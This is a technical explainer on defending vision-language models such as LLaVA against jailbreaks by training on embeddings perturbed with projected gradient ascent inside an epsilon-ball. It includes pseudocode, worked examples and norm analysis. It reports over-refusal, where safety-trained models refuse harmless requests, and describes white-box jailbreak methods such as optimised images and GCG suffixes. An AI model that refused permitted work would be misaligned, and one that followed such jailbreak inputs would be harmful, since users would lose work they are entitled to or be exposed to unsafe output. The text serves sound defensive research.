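# Projected gradient ascent on input embeddings as a training defence for vision-language models, and the role of the epsilon-ball

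## What problem does training on perturbed embeddings address?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that no viewer would notice, and the model may then misread the image or comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In adversarial training, a long-standing defence, the developer attacks the model during training and updates its weights so that it behaves well under the attack.

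This variant carries out the attack inside the model. The language model receives both images and text as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the developer uses projected gradient ascent to change those numbers in the direction that does the most damage. The epsilon-ball limits the change by keeping the new embeddings within a fixed distance ε of the originals.

### From pixels to an answer

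Many experiments in this field use LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open family of models introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It connects an image encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, which takes larger input images and replaces the projector's single linear layer with a small two-layer network.

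Suppose a user sends LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a street and asks what colour the bus is. The model works on a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, which yields 576 visual tokens, according to *Script* (2025). The encoder, CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, cuts the picture into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, 24 across and 24 down, and computes a vector for each. According to *OnceSelect* (2026), each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers, and the projector turns it into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The language model's vectors for words have the same length.

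The question takes a shorter route. A tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one 4,096-number vector for each token in a table. It then joins the visual tokens and the text embeddings into a single sequence. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the result compactly, with x for the image, φ for the encoder and P for the projector:

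$$H_0 = [\,H_0^v \,;\, H_0^t\,], \qquad H_0^v = P(\phi(x))$$

From here on, "input embeddings" means H₀, the combined sequence of visual tokens and text embeddings that enters the language model's first layer. The language model, a chat model called Vicuna, passes this sequence through its layers and generates the answer one token at a time.

Images and words can share an embedding space because of how the projector is trained. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu and colleagues first trained the projector alone on captioned images, with the encoder and the language model frozen, so that the language model could use the projector's outputs. They then trained the projector and the language model together. Visual tokens still differ from text embeddings in a way that matters a great deal to an attacker, because small changes to the pixels shift a visual token slightly, whereas a text embedding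 must be one of the rows of the embedding table.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversarial example as an input that is almost indistinguishable from natural data but that a network classifies wrongly. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and a bound on the size of δ serves as a proxy for "almost indistinguishable". For images, the usual measure is the l-infinity norm, the largest change in any coordinate. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows every colour value of every pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

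An attacker can aim for more than a wrong label when a model writes free text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, separate untargeted attacks, which make the correct answer less likely, from targeted ones, which make a sentence of the attacker's choosing more likely. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request it was supposed to refuse. Many jailbreaks of vision-language models are adversarial examples, but some involve no subtle perturbation. FigStep, for example, renders the harmful words as a picture of text.

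Images suit an attacker because pixel values are, for practical purposes, continuous. The gradient of the desired answer's probability shows how to adjust each of the 338,688 colour values in a LLaVA-1.5 input, so the attacker can repeatedly take a small step and recompute the gradient. Text doesn't allow small steps because tokens are discrete. A twenty-token suffix from a vocabulary of V entries has V²⁰ possible forms, and Fu and Wang (2026) note in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* that attacks of this kind need discrete optimisation, which requires heavy computation. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) called the visual input a weak link for this reason, and showed that a single optimised image could make a safety-trained model follow a wide range of harmful instructions.

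Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has them and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters. Usage varies, though, and Malik and colleagues apply "black-box" to an attacker who has the weights and gradients but does not know what random transformations the operator applies to incoming images.

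Of 65 works that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest were gray-box or mixed. But anyone who downloads an open model's weights has white-box access to it. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) design their defence assuming that the attacker has the defended model's weights and gradients.

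### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs. For a model that writes free text, this is its benchmark score on ordinary tasks such as captioning or answering questions about pictures. Robust accuracy is the same score under a specified attack within a specified radius, and it is of little use unless both are stated. Malik and colleagues, for example, report clean scores beside scores under l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255 and 8/255.

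Attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce harmful output, and it depends on who or what judges the output. Yin and colleagues ask GPT-4-turbo for a yes or no on each response. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, use a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The rates in the two studies are therefore not quite comparable.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is informative only alongside a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Weng and colleagues track a "False Harm Rate", the proportion of benign samples wrongly flagged as harmful. Ordinary safety training can also cause over-refusal. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a version of InternVL2-8B that became over-defensive after fine-tuning on safety data. Attacks succeeded less often, but the model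 became noticeably less helpful.

### Why safe answers alone leave a gap

The obvious remedy for jailbreaks is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. VLGuard, the dataset behind *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), provides such pairs for vision-language models, and fine-tuning on it works well against black-box attacks. Yin and colleagues found that it cut FigStep's success rate from 40% to 2% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

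Fine-tuning did not reliably stop white-box attacks. In the same tests, an attack called ImgJP, which optimises an image until the model tends to agree to the request, succeeded 75% of the time on the original 7B model and 88% of the time on the fine-tuned one. The success rate of GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, rose from 62% to 79%. On the 13B model, fine-tuning reduced ImgJP's success rate from 59% to 36% and GCG's from 64% to 26%, but these rates are still high for a model fine-tuned for safety. Weng and colleagues ran their own supervised fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5, and it reduced the success rate of an attack that optimises a separate image for each request only from 84.0% to 76.0%.

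Fine-tuning worked better against an earlier image attack that both groups also ran, which Weng and colleagues describe as optimising one universal pattern for all harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 64.5% to 19.0% in their experiment, and from 42.5% to 10% on the 7B model of Yin and colleagues. Fine-tuning seems to make white-box attacks harder without stopping an attacker who tailors the attack. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* explains that the attacker can take the fine-tuned weights and run the gradient search again. Its fine-tuned models became more toxic under a white-box image attack, though they remained safer than the original, and the paper left defending against such attacks to future work.

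### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search into the training loop. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

θ denotes the model's weights, (x, y) an input and its correct output drawn from the data 𝒟, L the loss, and 𝒮 the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's task. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the average loss small on those worst cases. If the loss were small for every δ in 𝒮, no allowed attack could succeed.

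Nobody finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a large network. Developers instead take a number of gradient steps and treat the result as close enough. Mądry and colleagues supported this shortcut by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and finding that the final losses clustered closely. Their image classifiers, trained with l-infinity balls, kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on a harder set of small colour photographs. The classifiers and images were small, so the clustering only suggests that the shortcut would work for a model with billions of weights. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) still lists this training method as the standard baseline.

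Defending against jailbreaks changes the objective a little, because the attacker and the developer care about different answers. Fu and Wang set out the version used in continuous adversarial training, which trains a text-only language model on perturbed token embeddings. Write E(x) for the embeddings of a harmful prompt x. The inner step makes the harmful response as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i} \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

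The outer step then trains the model, on the perturbed embeddings E(x) + δ*, to prefer a safe response over the harmful one. The constraint here is an l2 ball around each token, so the Euclidean length of each token's perturbation may not exceed ε. The outer objective also includes a utility loss, computed on ordinary questions with their proper answers, which penalises the model for refusing everything.

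### Where the perturbation can enter

A perturbation can enter a LLaVA-type model at four places. The counts below are for one image in LLaVA-1.5 with the 7B language model.

| Site | What changes | Adjustable numbers | What each gradient step passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | 338,688 | Encoder, projector, language model |
| Encoder features | 576 vectors before the projector | 589,824 | Projector, language model |
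| Input embeddings | Visual tokens, text embeddings or both | 2,359,296, plus 4,096 per text token | Language model |
| Hidden layers | Activations inside the language model | The same again at each layer | The layers above the perturbed one |

Published work does not always use these names. Weng and colleagues refer to the latent space of image-text embeddings, but theirs is a hidden-layer method because it inserts perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the language model. They also have a pixel version. Yin and colleagues work at the input embeddings, but without an epsilon-ball. They place blocks of freely optimised vectors before and after the harmful question, and the block in front takes the place of an adversarial image.

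Other designs perturb only part of the sequence. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for vision-language models, perturbs the instruction embeddings within a ball whose radius is 10% of their median norm. This made the model more robust to changes in a question's wording. Robustness to altered images also required perturbing images in training, even though the instruction and visual tokens share an embedding space.

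Developers perturb input embeddings mainly to reduce computation. Embeddings are continuous, so gradient steps apply directly to text as well as images, without a slow search through the vocabulary. Image and text embeddings also have the same width and sit in the same sequence, so one procedure can attack either or both. Yin and colleagues warn that perturbing only one modality may produce a weak attack. The image encoder also does not need to run again at each gradient step, because everything before the language model stays fixed. This probably saves less computation than avoiding the vocabulary search, since the language model is much larger than the encoder and must still run forwards and backwards at every step.

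A drawback of training on perturbed embeddings is that no user can send these inputs. A perturbed text embedding will usually match no entry in the vocabulary. A perturbed visual token may not match any picture either, because the visual tokens hold about seven times as many numbers as the pixels they come from, so real images can produce only a small part of the possible token values. Fu and Wang set out to explain why training on such inputs should help against prompts that people can type.

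## How does projected gradient ascent on embeddings work?

Each training update has an inner search for a damaging perturbation and an outer adjustment of the weights. The pseudocode below shows a version for jailbreaks that uses an l-infinity ball. K is the number of ascent steps, α is the step size, η is the learning rate for the weights, and H is the sequence of input embeddings, written H₀ above.

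```
 1. Draw harmful examples (x, y_safe, y_harm) and ordinary examples (u, y_util)
 2. H ← embed(x)
 3. δ ← 0, or a random point in the ε-ball
 4. Freeze the weights θ
 5. Repeat K times:
 6.     g ← gradient of log p(y_harm | H + δ) with respect to δ
 7.     δ ← δ + α · sign(g)          (ascent step)
 8.     δ ← clip(δ, −ε, +ε)          (projection)
 9. Detach δ and unfreeze θ
10. L ← toward loss and away loss at H + δ, plus utility loss on u
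11. θ ← θ − η · gradient of L with respect to θ
```

Line 2 runs only once per update, because no weight changes until line 11. The perturbation δ has the same shape as H, so a developer who wants to attack only the image can keep the text rows of δ at zero. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) perturbed image features and word embeddings one modality at a time. It used an earlier generation of models, which answered visual questions by picking from a fixed list.

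The log-probability in line 6 is the sum of the log-probabilities of the harmful answer's tokens. The developer appends the unperturbed answer to the perturbed prompt and runs a single forward pass, which gives the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it.

Starting the perturbation at zero is simplest, but a random start helps avoid misleading gradients. According to the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a model can learn a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training points and steep just beside them. An attack that always starts at the training point then gets misleading gradients. For an l-infinity ball, the developer draws each coordinate uniformly between −ε and ε. Gan and colleagues, who used a Frobenius ball, also divided each draw by the square root of the number of coordinates so that the starting point could not lie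 outside the ball. Mądry and colleagues consider one random start per update enough, since each example gets a new one the next time it comes up in training.

### The ascent step

Write J(δ) for whatever the attack is trying to raise and g for its gradient. For a small step s, J rises by approximately gᵀs, so the best step of a given size is the one with the largest inner product with g. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, define the step this way for any choice of ball. If the l-infinity norm of s may not exceed α, then

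$$g^\top s=\sum_i g_i s_i\;\le\;\sum_i |g_i|\,|s_i|\;\le\;\alpha\sum_i |g_i|=\alpha\|g\|_1$$

Both inequalities become equalities when every coordinate of s equals α times the sign of the matching coordinate of g, so the sign step in line 7 is steepest ascent under the l-infinity norm. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full α, even if its gradient is tiny, because the norm depends only on the largest change and moving the other coordinates just as far doesn't increase it.

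Under the l2 norm, a large move in one coordinate leaves less room for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives gᵀs ≤ α‖g‖₂, with equality when s points along the gradient:

$$s=\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Gan and colleagues took this normalised-gradient step, using the Frobenius norm instead of the l2 norm because their perturbation was a matrix. Normalised-gradient steps and sign steps both discard the gradient's length, so α alone determines how far δ moves. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps partly because this makes the step size easier to set.

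Published methods don't always match the step to the ball's norm. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained text-only models with an l2 ball around each token embedding, but their update formula uses the sign step. This still raises the objective if the step is small enough, although another direction would raise it faster for the same Euclidean distance. A sign step of α also has a Euclidean length much larger than α, reaching 64α for a token with 4,096 coordinates.

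### Projection

After a few steps δ may lie outside the ball, and projection replaces it with the nearest point inside. Call the overshooting perturbation u. For the l-infinity ball, the task is to find the z that minimises the squared distance

$$\sum_i (z_i-u_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |z_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

Each term and each constraint involves only one coordinate, so we can compute the projection separately for each coordinate by finding the number between −ε and ε closest to uᵢ. That number is uᵢ itself if uᵢ is already in range and the nearer endpoint otherwise, so projecting onto the l-infinity ball means clipping each coordinate to [−ε, ε].

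For the l2 ball, every point z inside is at least ‖u‖₂ − ε away from u, by the triangle inequality, and shrinking u to length ε achieves exactly that distance. The projection rescales the whole vector and keeps its direction:

$$\Pi(u)=u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\epsilon}{\|u\|_2}\right)$$

Projecting onto an l2 ball also requires choosing which vector to rescale. Xhonneux and colleagues define a separate ball for each token, which requires rescaling each row of δ separately, whereas Gan and colleagues rescale the perturbation of a whole modality at once. An l-infinity ball doesn't require this choice, because clipping gives the same result either way.

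Attacks on pixels have a second constraint, which Weng and colleagues include in the pixel version of their method: the altered colour values must still form a valid image. Embeddings have no fixed valid range, so the ball is the only limit on δ. Without it, an attacker could replace the input altogether. Weng and colleagues' formula for perturbing image-text representations specifies no ball.

Most papers call the procedure projected gradient descent, or PGD, because gradient ascent on a loss is the same as gradient descent on its negative. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, calls that name incorrect and uses "ascent" instead.

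### A worked example

A scorer with three weights, w = (2, −1, 0.5), illustrates the whole procedure. The embedding is x = (0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and the correct label is +1, which the scorer predicts when the score w·x is positive. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.35, so the prediction is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), which falls as the score rises, so the attack increases the loss by lowering the score. The ε-ball has radius ε = 0.1, and the step size is 0.04.

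The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative multiple of w, so its signs are (−, +, −) at every x. Each sign step lowers the score by 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.14 until clipping takes effect. The last column shows the same attack with normalised-gradient steps and an l2 ball of the same radius.

| Step | δ before clipping | δ after clipping | Score, l-infinity ball | Score, l2 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
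| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04, −0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04, −0.04) | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08, −0.08) | (−0.08, 0.08, −0.08) | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12, −0.12) | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The l-infinity attack ends in a corner of the box, and further steps would leave it there. Its total change to the score is −0.35, which equals −ε‖w‖₁, as the derivation of the sign step predicts. The l2 attack changes the score by −ε‖w‖₂, or about −0.23. It lowers the score less because its ball is smaller. The corner is at a Euclidean distance of 0.17 from x, outside the l2 ball of radius 0.1.

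The outer half of the update adjusts the weights w. At the perturbed input x + δ = (0.2, 0.3, −0.2), the score is zero, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −0.5 times that input. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (2.1, −0.85, 0.4). The score on the original x rises to 0.42, while the l1 norm of w falls from 3.5 to 3.35. A new attack of the same radius can lower the score only to 0.42 − 0.335 = 0.085, which is still positive, so the prediction does not change.

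Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the linear case to explain why small perturbations do so much harm. If a linear scorer has n weights with an average absolute value of m, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of coordinates, although no coordinate moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel out. In their experiments, a digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of images altered with sign perturbations. Adversarial training cut the error to 17.9%, but training on random noise of ±ε per pixel left it at 86.2%.

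### One step or several

If the attack starts at zero and takes a single sign step of size ε, the result is ε·sign(g), which is already inside the ball, so clipping doesn't change it. This single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Cevher gets the same result by taking one plain gradient step long enough that every coordinate overshoots the box, then clipping it to the corner ε·sign(g). Repeating the sign step K times, with a fresh gradient and a projection each time, gives the l-infinity form of PGD that Mądry and colleagues trained against.

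A linear scorer doesn't need the extra steps. In the worked example, a single FGSM step of 0.1 would have reached the corner, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an l-infinity attack of radius 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes as δ changes, so a direction computed at the start may be poor by the edge of the ball.

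Training against the one-step attack, FGSM, can leave a network defenceless against multi-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of a network on small colour photographs with an l-infinity radius of 8 colour steps, one against FGSM and the other against seven-step PGD. The FGSM-trained copy classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, but 0.0% of seven-step PGD images. The PGD-trained copy classified 56.1% of FGSM images and 50.0% of PGD images correctly. The first copy had learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Cevher describes the same failure and attributes it to curvature. A single step is a sensible attack only while the loss is close to linear across the ball, and training can make it less linear.

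It is unclear how far this warning applies to fine-tuning a language model on embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one-step training protected a 2-billion-parameter text model against optimised suffixes about as well as ten-step training did.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The loop works for any objective J that has a gradient. With y as the right answer, untargeted and targeted attacks use these objectives:

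$$J_{\text{untargeted}}(\delta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid H+\delta),\qquad J_{\text{targeted}}(\delta)=\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid H+\delta)$$

The untargeted form suits a question such as the colour of a bus, where any wrong answer is a failure. Gan and colleagues used it, though to improve performance on ordinary inputs and not for security. It suits jailbreaks less well. Xhonneux and colleagues train with one fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that", and an attack that only made this sentence unlikely could succeed by eliciting gibberish or a differently worded refusal. A targeted attack searches for embeddings that make the model comply.

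A targeted attack needs a harmful answer to aim at for each harmful request, so the method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) requires two datasets, one of desirable behaviours and one of undesirable ones. It uses targeted PGD to find a perturbation δ, bounded in l2 norm, to a language model's hidden activations. The method treats the model as two functions in sequence, where f computes the activations and g turns them into output probabilities, and adds δ to the output of f. If f only embeds the input, this is the same as perturbing the input embeddings.

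### The outer losses

Once the attack has produced its perturbation δ*, the developer computes up to three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid H+\delta^*)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid H+\delta^*)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}=-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{util}}\mid H_u)$$

Lowering the toward loss makes the safe answer more likely on the perturbed input, and lowering the away loss makes the harmful one less likely. The utility loss uses the unperturbed embeddings H_u of an ordinary request. Xhonneux and colleagues weight the three losses 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and use seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Weng and colleagues use only the toward and utility losses in the first stage of their method for vision-language models.

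The away loss has no minimum, so a model can always lower it further by making the harmful answer less probable. In early experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, it tended to dominate training, and when it did, the model generally stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore clamped the away loss below a threshold, −5 in most runs, and the toward loss below 0.5. They also tried a bounded away loss, which penalises −log(1 − p) for a harmful answer of probability p, but it worked considerably worse, and they found no setting of it that left the model both robust and useful.

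Another option folds the toward and away losses into a single comparison with a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model with frozen weights:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid H+\delta^*)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid H)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid H+\delta^*)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{harm}}\mid H)}$$

Weng and colleagues raise h with the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. CAPO, a second algorithm from Xhonneux and colleagues, pulls h towards a fixed target instead of raising it indefinitely. Comparing the model with the reference model discourages it from drifting far, so CAPO needs no ordinary examples. In both methods, the reference model receives the clean input. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave the reference model the perturbed input in a DPO setting, training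 became unstable.

### Why the update can treat δ as a constant

The perturbation that maximises the loss depends on the weights, but line 9 detaches δ, so the update in line 11 ignores that dependence. This is justified by Danskin's theorem, which states that if a single perturbation δ* maximises the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss with δ* held fixed.

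The theorem's conditions do not hold for a deep network. PGD finds local maxima, and there may be many of them. The gradient at a single maximiser does not always give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues argued that it does. Cevher gives a counterexample with a single weight w, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of wδ. The worst-case loss is |w|, and at w = 0 every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, the update makes w negative, and the worst-case loss goes up. Cevher adds that this does not seem to matter in practice, and the adversarial loss did fall steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained their networks.

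Targeted training also departs from the theorem because the attack and the training loss no longer act on the same quantity. The attack raises the probability of the harmful answer and the away loss lowers it, so those two form a true min-max pair. The toward loss, however, concerns the safe answer, and the perturbation that makes compliance most likely need not be the one that makes refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered a separate attack on the safe answer but left it to future work because of the extra computation. A method with only toward and utility losses, such as the first stage of Weng and colleagues' training, therefore trains the model to refuse on inputs chosen to provoke compliance, which is not strictly a min-max problem.

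### Which weights change

θ can stand for all of a model's weights or a small part of them. Xhonneux et al. and Weng et al. both train low-rank adapters (LoRA) on all linear layers. LoRA freezes each existing weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. The attack in lines 5 to 8 runs on the model with its current adapters, so each new perturbation targets the defence as trained so far.

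A developer who also trains the projector or the embedding table has to recompute H after every weight update. Training the projector could also make a fixed ε negligible by increasing the norms of the visual tokens. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar effect when they perturbed hidden units whose values had no upper limit. The network made those values so large that a perturbation of fixed size became negligible. Freezing everything before the language model prevents the visual tokens from growing in this way.

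### The cost of an update

Each ascent step takes one forward pass to compute the objective and one backward pass to compute its gradient. Ordinary adversarial training then needs one more of each for the weight update, so training with K ascent steps takes 2(K + 1) passes per example, compared with 2 for normal training. The seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues therefore took eight times as many passes as normal training.

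The jailbreak version needs two extra pairs of passes for each harmful example, because the toward and away losses score different answers. Ordinary examples need one pair and no attack. For a batch with b_harm harmful and b_util ordinary examples, the count is

$$2\,\big[\,b_{\text{util}}+b_{\text{harm}}(K+2)\,\big]$$

With ten ascent steps, a harmful example takes 24 passes. Xhonneux and colleagues use seven unattacked examples for each harmful one, so a group of eight takes 38 passes, compared with 18 for the same losses without an attack. The attack only about doubles the number of passes because most of the batch is never attacked. The true overhead is probably smaller still, because a backward pass during the attack doesn't have to compute gradients for the weights. *FreeLB* (2019) and Gan and colleagues do compute them at every ascent step and add them up for the weight update, so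 the attack's passes also train the model.

The alternative for text is to search over real tokens during training. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains on suffixes found by the GCG attack. One R2D2 attack took 2,570 passes, even with shortcuts, while ten steps on embeddings took 20. They reported a 299-fold reduction in passes over a whole training run for CAPO, one version of their method. By their totals, the version with separate toward, away and utility losses used about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

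Those measurements come from text-only models with sequences of at most 256 tokens. One image in LLaVA-1.5 adds 576 visual tokens, and Weng and colleagues cite up to 2,880 for LLaVA models. Training a vision-language model this way takes the same number of passes, but each pass processes several times as many tokens.

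## What does the epsilon-ball constraint do in embedding space?

The ball keeps a perturbed input close enough to the original that the training answer is still correct. Without the ball, the search could replace the whole input. For example, if the developer trains the model to answer that a bus is red, the search could turn the photograph's embeddings into those of a green bus, and the weight update would then teach the model to call a green bus red.

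The same thing can happen in the jailbreak version, where the training answer is a refusal. If δ has no limit, the best value the attack can reach doesn't depend on the original request:

$$\sup_{\delta}\,\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid H+\delta)\;=\;\sup_{Z}\,\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid Z)$$

Z stands for any sequence with the same number of vectors as H, so a search that starts from a bread recipe can reach the same embeddings as one that starts from a request for a weapon. The embeddings it finds may no longer represent a harmful request, and a model trained to refuse them may learn to refuse other things too.

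None of the models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested withstood an unbounded attack. The loss on the harmful answer fell to zero every time, even for the adversarially trained models. However, those models resisted better than the originals when the attack stayed inside the epsilon-ball. Yin and colleagues use no ball, but they avoid overwriting the request by optimising only the extra vectors around it.

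A person can check whether a pixel bound preserves an image's meaning by looking at the altered image. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered a photograph of a busy street within an l-infinity radius of 4/255, and LLaVA responded by inviting the user to visit a web address. The altered picture still shows a busy street, so the original caption is still correct. Nobody can tell by reading an embedding of 4,096 numbers whether it still means "bus". The developer has to assume that embeddings within ε of the original keep its meaning, so both the radius and the shape of the ball are modelling choices.

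### How far can a token move?

An l-infinity radius sounds small because it limits each coordinate separately, but the allowed changes add up. For n tokens of d coordinates each, the largest Euclidean lengths are

$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\sqrt{d},\qquad \|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon\sqrt{nd}$$

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, one token can move by up to 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. The 576 visual tokens of a LLaVA-1.5 image can together move by up to 0.01 × 1,536 = 15.36.

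Whether 0.64 is a lot depends on how long the token's vector is. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the vectors that enter the language model in four vision-language models:

| Model | Mean l2 norm, visual tokens | Mean l2 norm, text tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

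In LLaVA-1.5, a move of 0.64 is 59% of the average length of a text token's embedding but only 1.6% of the average for a visual token, so the same radius constrains images much more tightly than text. A move of this size can turn the average text vector by up to 36 degrees, but the average visual vector by less than one degree.

Visual tokens also vary widely in norm. In LLaVA-1.5, their average norm is 39.96, with a standard deviation of 45.58. For *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the 7B model on 5,000 image-text pairs and found visual norms from about 10 to 1,000, while text norms averaged 0.83 and peaked at 1.22. A move of 0.64 is 6.4% of the smallest of these visual norms and less than 0.1% of the largest.

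These comparisons would mislead if a few very large coordinates accounted for most of a visual token's length, because ε could then be large relative to the others. *LatentLens* (2026) examined the longest visual token in each of several models and found uniformly larger values across all of its 3,584 to 4,096 coordinates. If LLaVA-1.5 is similar, a typical coordinate is about 0.62 in a visual token and 0.017 in a text token, compared with an ε of 0.01.

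In most current language models, a perturbation's effect depends on its size relative to the token's embedding, because the model rescales each token's vector to a standard length before computing attention. To first order, the change in the rescaled vector is proportional to ‖δᵢ‖/‖hᵢ‖, where δᵢ is the perturbation and hᵢ is the token's embedding. In LLaVA-1.5, a given δᵢ therefore disturbs an average text token 37 times as much as an average visual token.

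An embedding's length matters as well as its direction. The model carries the original vector forward without rescaling it and adds each layer's output to it, so length affects how quickly later layers can change a token. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) shrank the projected visual embeddings to a hundredth of their length, which leaves their directions unchanged, and the model's visual understanding got worse.

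A developer who attacks both modalities could give each a separate radius, proportional to the typical norm of its embeddings. In LLaVA-1.5, an ε of 0.01 for visual tokens would correspond to about 0.00027 for text. Xhonneux and colleagues set their radius relative to the average size of a model's token embeddings, but they worked only with text, where one average is enough.

A radius also doesn't transfer from one model to another. Qi and colleagues rescaled visual tokens to match the norms of text embeddings, which improved spatial reasoning, and Li and colleagues inserted a normalisation layer after the projector for a similar purpose. In a model modified this way, an ε of 0.01 that had tightly constrained image embeddings would become as loose as it is for text embeddings.

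### Three shapes of ball

Published embedding-space methods mostly use l2 balls around each token or a Frobenius ball around a whole matrix. The table compares these with an l-infinity ball for 576 tokens of 4,096 coordinates. The radii are set so that all three allow the same total movement.

| Ball | Radius | Largest change to one coordinate | Largest change to one token (l2) | Largest change to all tokens (Frobenius) |
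|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 15.36 |
| Per-token l2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 15.36 |
| Frobenius | 15.36 | 15.36 | 15.36 | 15.36 |

At these radii, the l-infinity ball lies inside the per-token l2 ball, which lies inside the Frobenius ball. Each larger ball lets the attack concentrate its changes more.

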